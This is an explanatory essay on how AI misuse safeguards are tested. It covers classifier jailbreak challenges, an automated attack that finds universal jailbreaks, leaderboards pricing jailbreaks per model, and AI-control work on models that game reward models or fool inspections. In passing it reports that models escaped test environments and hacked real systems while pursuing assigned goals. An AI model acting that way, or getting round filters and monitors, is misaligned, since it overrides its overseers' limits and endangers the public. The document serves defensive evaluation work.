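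Anthropic invited the public to attack the less restrictive version in February 2025. Participants had to get Claude to answer chemical weapons questions at eight levels. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, in more than 300,000 chats. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

The public challenge was more informative than the earlier results. The early version's success did not carry over to the practical version, and the 4.4% figure came from a static test that could not show whether a universal jailbreak existed. The challenge showed that the filters can be broken. About 99% of participants failed to finish, which suggests that breaking the filters takes considerable effort, but a successful participant could have shared the method with the rest.

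Anthropic has since replaced these filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain that the older system checked replies without considering the rest of the conversation, which attackers could exploit. The new system reads the request and reply together. It screens all traffic with a check that takes little compute, then sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier that takes more. The new system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got all eight test questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

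Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), a team that included UK AISI researchers, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* what they believe is the first fully automated attack to find universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker only needs to know whether the filter flagged each request. Because the search triggers many flags before it succeeds, the researchers recommend monitoring across many requests. Their result counts against relying on a filter that judges each exchange separately, but it supports the argument that monitoring can make an attack impractical.

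Monitoring is harder to evaluate from outside than a filter. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations. These cases show that the company finds and stops some worrying uses, but not how many it misses. Evaluators could estimate that by making realistic misuse attempts from ordinary accounts and counting how many the company detects.

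### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a ranking of deployed models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. To produce it, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations.

The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The team tried each attack on eight requests per field, then tried the promising attacks on 24 other requests. If an attack still did well, the team ran it on a full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one field.

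| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had no universal jailbreaks in these tests. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at the two companies. The difference between the models is far too large for chance or judging errors to explain.

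The team checked its automatic judge against human labels on 600 replies. After reviewing the disagreements, they found that the judge had wrongly marked 2.3% of harmless replies as successful attacks and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. Two hundred of the replies came from earlier Claude and GPT models, and the reviewers found no successful attacks among them, so there is little sign that the judge missed attacks on those models. The results measure how often the models gave harmful answers, but not how much those answers would have helped an attacker, because nobody checked whether they were accurate.

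All of the attacks were static, which matters most for the two models that held. Timm and colleagues excluded any method that changes an attack in response to the target model, mainly because such methods cost too much to run on this scale. They acknowledge that these methods can work especially well against the strongest safeguards, and name the attack by Davies and colleagues as an example. Claude Fable 5 therefore did not face the type of automated attack that had already worked against Constitutional Classifiers. (The tests of Fable 5 also took place after Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak that led to the June restrictions.)

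### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, which Timm and colleagues calculated by dividing what they spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They also estimated what an attacker who needs only one would have to spend. In outline,

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per query} \times \text{attacks tried} \times \text{queries per attack}.$$

The second estimate adjusts for near-duplicate attacks, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ideas. It also depends on how efficiently the attacker spends money. For chemical weapons requests, the estimated cost of breaking Grok 4.5 was $102 if the attacker quickly dropped unpromising attacks and $719 if they tested every attack in full. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on cyber requests, the figures were $581 and about $6,200. Different assumptions gave very different costs but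 the same ranking of the models.

The estimated cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber field depends heavily on the method. The announcement's figure is $24, but the second estimate is $206, the highest for any field in which Grok broke. According to the announcement, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field. The technical report does not support this, because random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four models.

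For models and fields where no universal jailbreak was found, FAR.AI puts the minimum cost of finding one at about $14,200. The reasoning is similar to the earlier calculation for zero successes in 300 attempts, and it likewise doesn't account for different kinds of attack, which might cost much less. An attacker could also get lucky and find a jailbreak early. The figure is best read as a rough indication, because the report gives the same amount in every such case even though its formula depends on the price per query.

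These prices leave out the attacker's time, the cost of building FAR.AI's tools and any accounts lost to bans. Timm and colleagues say the figures are useful for comparing models but do not show what an attacker without those tools would actually pay. One can still conclude that Grok and Gemini were much easier to break with common methods than Claude and GPT were.

FAR.AI also used the tests to define a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. Version 1.0 requires that no common jailbreak, or combination of them, reliably gets a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other companies already use defenses that meet this requirement, so FAR.AI treats failure as evidence of poor engineering. It recommends measures including checking a model's reasoning and internal signals, placing separate filters on requests and replies, and training the model to prioritize its developer's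 instructions over a user's.

A model that fails the standard has a weakness that an attacker could find with little effort, but FAR.AI states plainly that a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. This is a sensible way to use a static test. The standard could serve a purpose like that of AutoAttack for image defenses, although AutoAttack is more demanding because it optimizes each attack against the model under test.

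### Why one attempt is not enough

Gray Swan, a security company that runs red-teaming competitions, publishes another public ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It reports the chance that a jailbreak attack succeeds in one attempt. In November 2026, the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical weapons requests and 2.9% for biological ones. The rates for Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%.

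Even a success rate as low as 1.4% per attempt would give an attacker about even odds of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, so a tester has to measure the success rate over the number of attempts that matters.

Estimating the success rate of repeated attacks from the single-attempt rate can be misleading if the estimate assumes that attempts are independent. In prompt injection results reproduced by Schneier on Security, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. With 15 independent attempts, the rate would be about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. This is probably because some test cases were much easier to attack than others, so repeated failures tended to fall on the hard ones. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the same calculation would have given too low a rate, because the attackers learned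 from earlier replies.

Claude Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for a single attempt. The other GPT-5.6 models reached 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts.

Gray Swan's contest results, apparently from November 2026, show the same problem on a larger scale. Only 2.8% of the 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, broke a model at least once. The tracker counts every message as an attempt, so a long conversation that ends in success also adds many failures to the total. For a company that expects determined attackers, the 26% is more relevant than the 2.8%, though participants could choose from 26 models, some much weaker than others.

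The contests also measure something different from the benchmarks, because contest participants can adapt their attacks to the model they are testing. Gray Swan builds benchmarks from attacks saved from its contests, and saved attacks often fail on a different model, as they did in *Adaptive Adversaries*. If Gray Swan replays them unchanged, a new model could score low partly because the attacks were written for other models.

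Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents companies from training on them. It also develops Cygnet, the defended model that human testers broke in 2024, so it both sells and evaluates safeguards. The tracker has an independence policy, but readers of its rankings of other companies' products should still know about this commercial interest.

### A standard that rises with capability

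On November 30, 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

The announcement came four months after FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5. The two findings are compatible because FAR.AI used common static attacks and a model available in July, while Anthropic was deciding whether its filters were good enough for stronger models. A harmful answer from a stronger model can do more damage, so a failure rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for a more capable one.

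The GovAI report recommends that companies say in advance how their safeguard requirements will become stricter as models become more useful for biological misuse. That would make decisions like Anthropic's easier to check. Otherwise, a company could raise its standard when it can tolerate a delay and lower it when a competitor is ahead, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the change was justified. A published threshold would also help settle when a pause should end.

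By pausing, Anthropic acted on evidence that its safeguards were too weak, at a cost to its business. The pause doesn't show that the improved filters will be strong enough. The history of Constitutional Classifiers suggests that Anthropic should test the exact version it plans to release against attackers who know how it works.

### When the adversary is not a person

Some safety measures are meant to control or correct an AI system rather than stop a human attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that the same weakness matters for these measures. Many methods for making AI systems act as intended use a helper model. In a common kind of training, for example, a reward model scores the main model's answers, and training adjusts the main model to get higher scores.

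The reward model gives some bad answers high scores. Training can't distinguish those answers from good ones, so it can push the main model toward them, even without any deceptive intent in the main model. The training procedure searches for inputs that the reward model misjudges, as PGD searches for images that a classifier gets wrong.

The size of this threat depends on how strongly training optimizes against the helper. According to the FAR.AI essay, the risk is high when the helper's judgments directly determine what the main model learns. It is lower when the model learns by imitating examples, because finding the helper's errors then brings no reward. The essay's rating is low to medium for tools that only inspect a finished model. Developers still optimize against such a tool to some extent if they keep changing the model until it passes, much as researchers can gradually fit their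 methods to a test set.

A model that has long-term goals and understands that it is being tested might try to fool even a final inspection. According to the essay, this would be difficult because the model may know little about the inspection and cannot practice against it. The adaptive attacks of 2025 often relied on dozens or hundreds of attempts with feedback, so their lesson applies more directly to helpers that a model encounters throughout training than to a check it encounters once.

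Part of the essay's evidence that greater ability will not solve the robustness problem comes from Go. Researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, in 97% of games. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The essay gives subjective estimates of a 20% chance that someone will solve the robustness problem before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that nobody ever will. Its discussion of image defenses also relied on DiffPure's original ImageNet result, which later re-tests lowered.

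The essay considers two responses. Developers could make the helpers more robust, but researchers have spent years on this with modest results. Developers could instead design training methods that still work when a helper makes exploitable mistakes. The essay favors the second approach because fewer people had tried it at the time, though it does not claim to offer such a method.

Work on AI control applies adaptive testing to this problem more directly. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a capable model might try to get around its safeguards. One team designed procedures for using the model safely, and a red team that knew the procedures decided how the model would try to defeat them. This follows the 2019 advice to assume that the attacker understands the defense, but treats the model itself as the attacker.

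The comparison has become less hypothetical. CyberScoop reports that models from several companies escaped their test environments during the summer of 2026, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing an assigned goal. Bans and account monitoring, which make attacks harder for humans, don't work the same way against a model that the company is running. But the company can restrict the model's access, record what it does and shut it down.

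Like any other attacker, a red team that plays the part of a model may fail only because it did not find the right strategy. This is harder to rule out when the model may be better at the task than the red team, because people cannot easily imitate an adversary more capable than they are.
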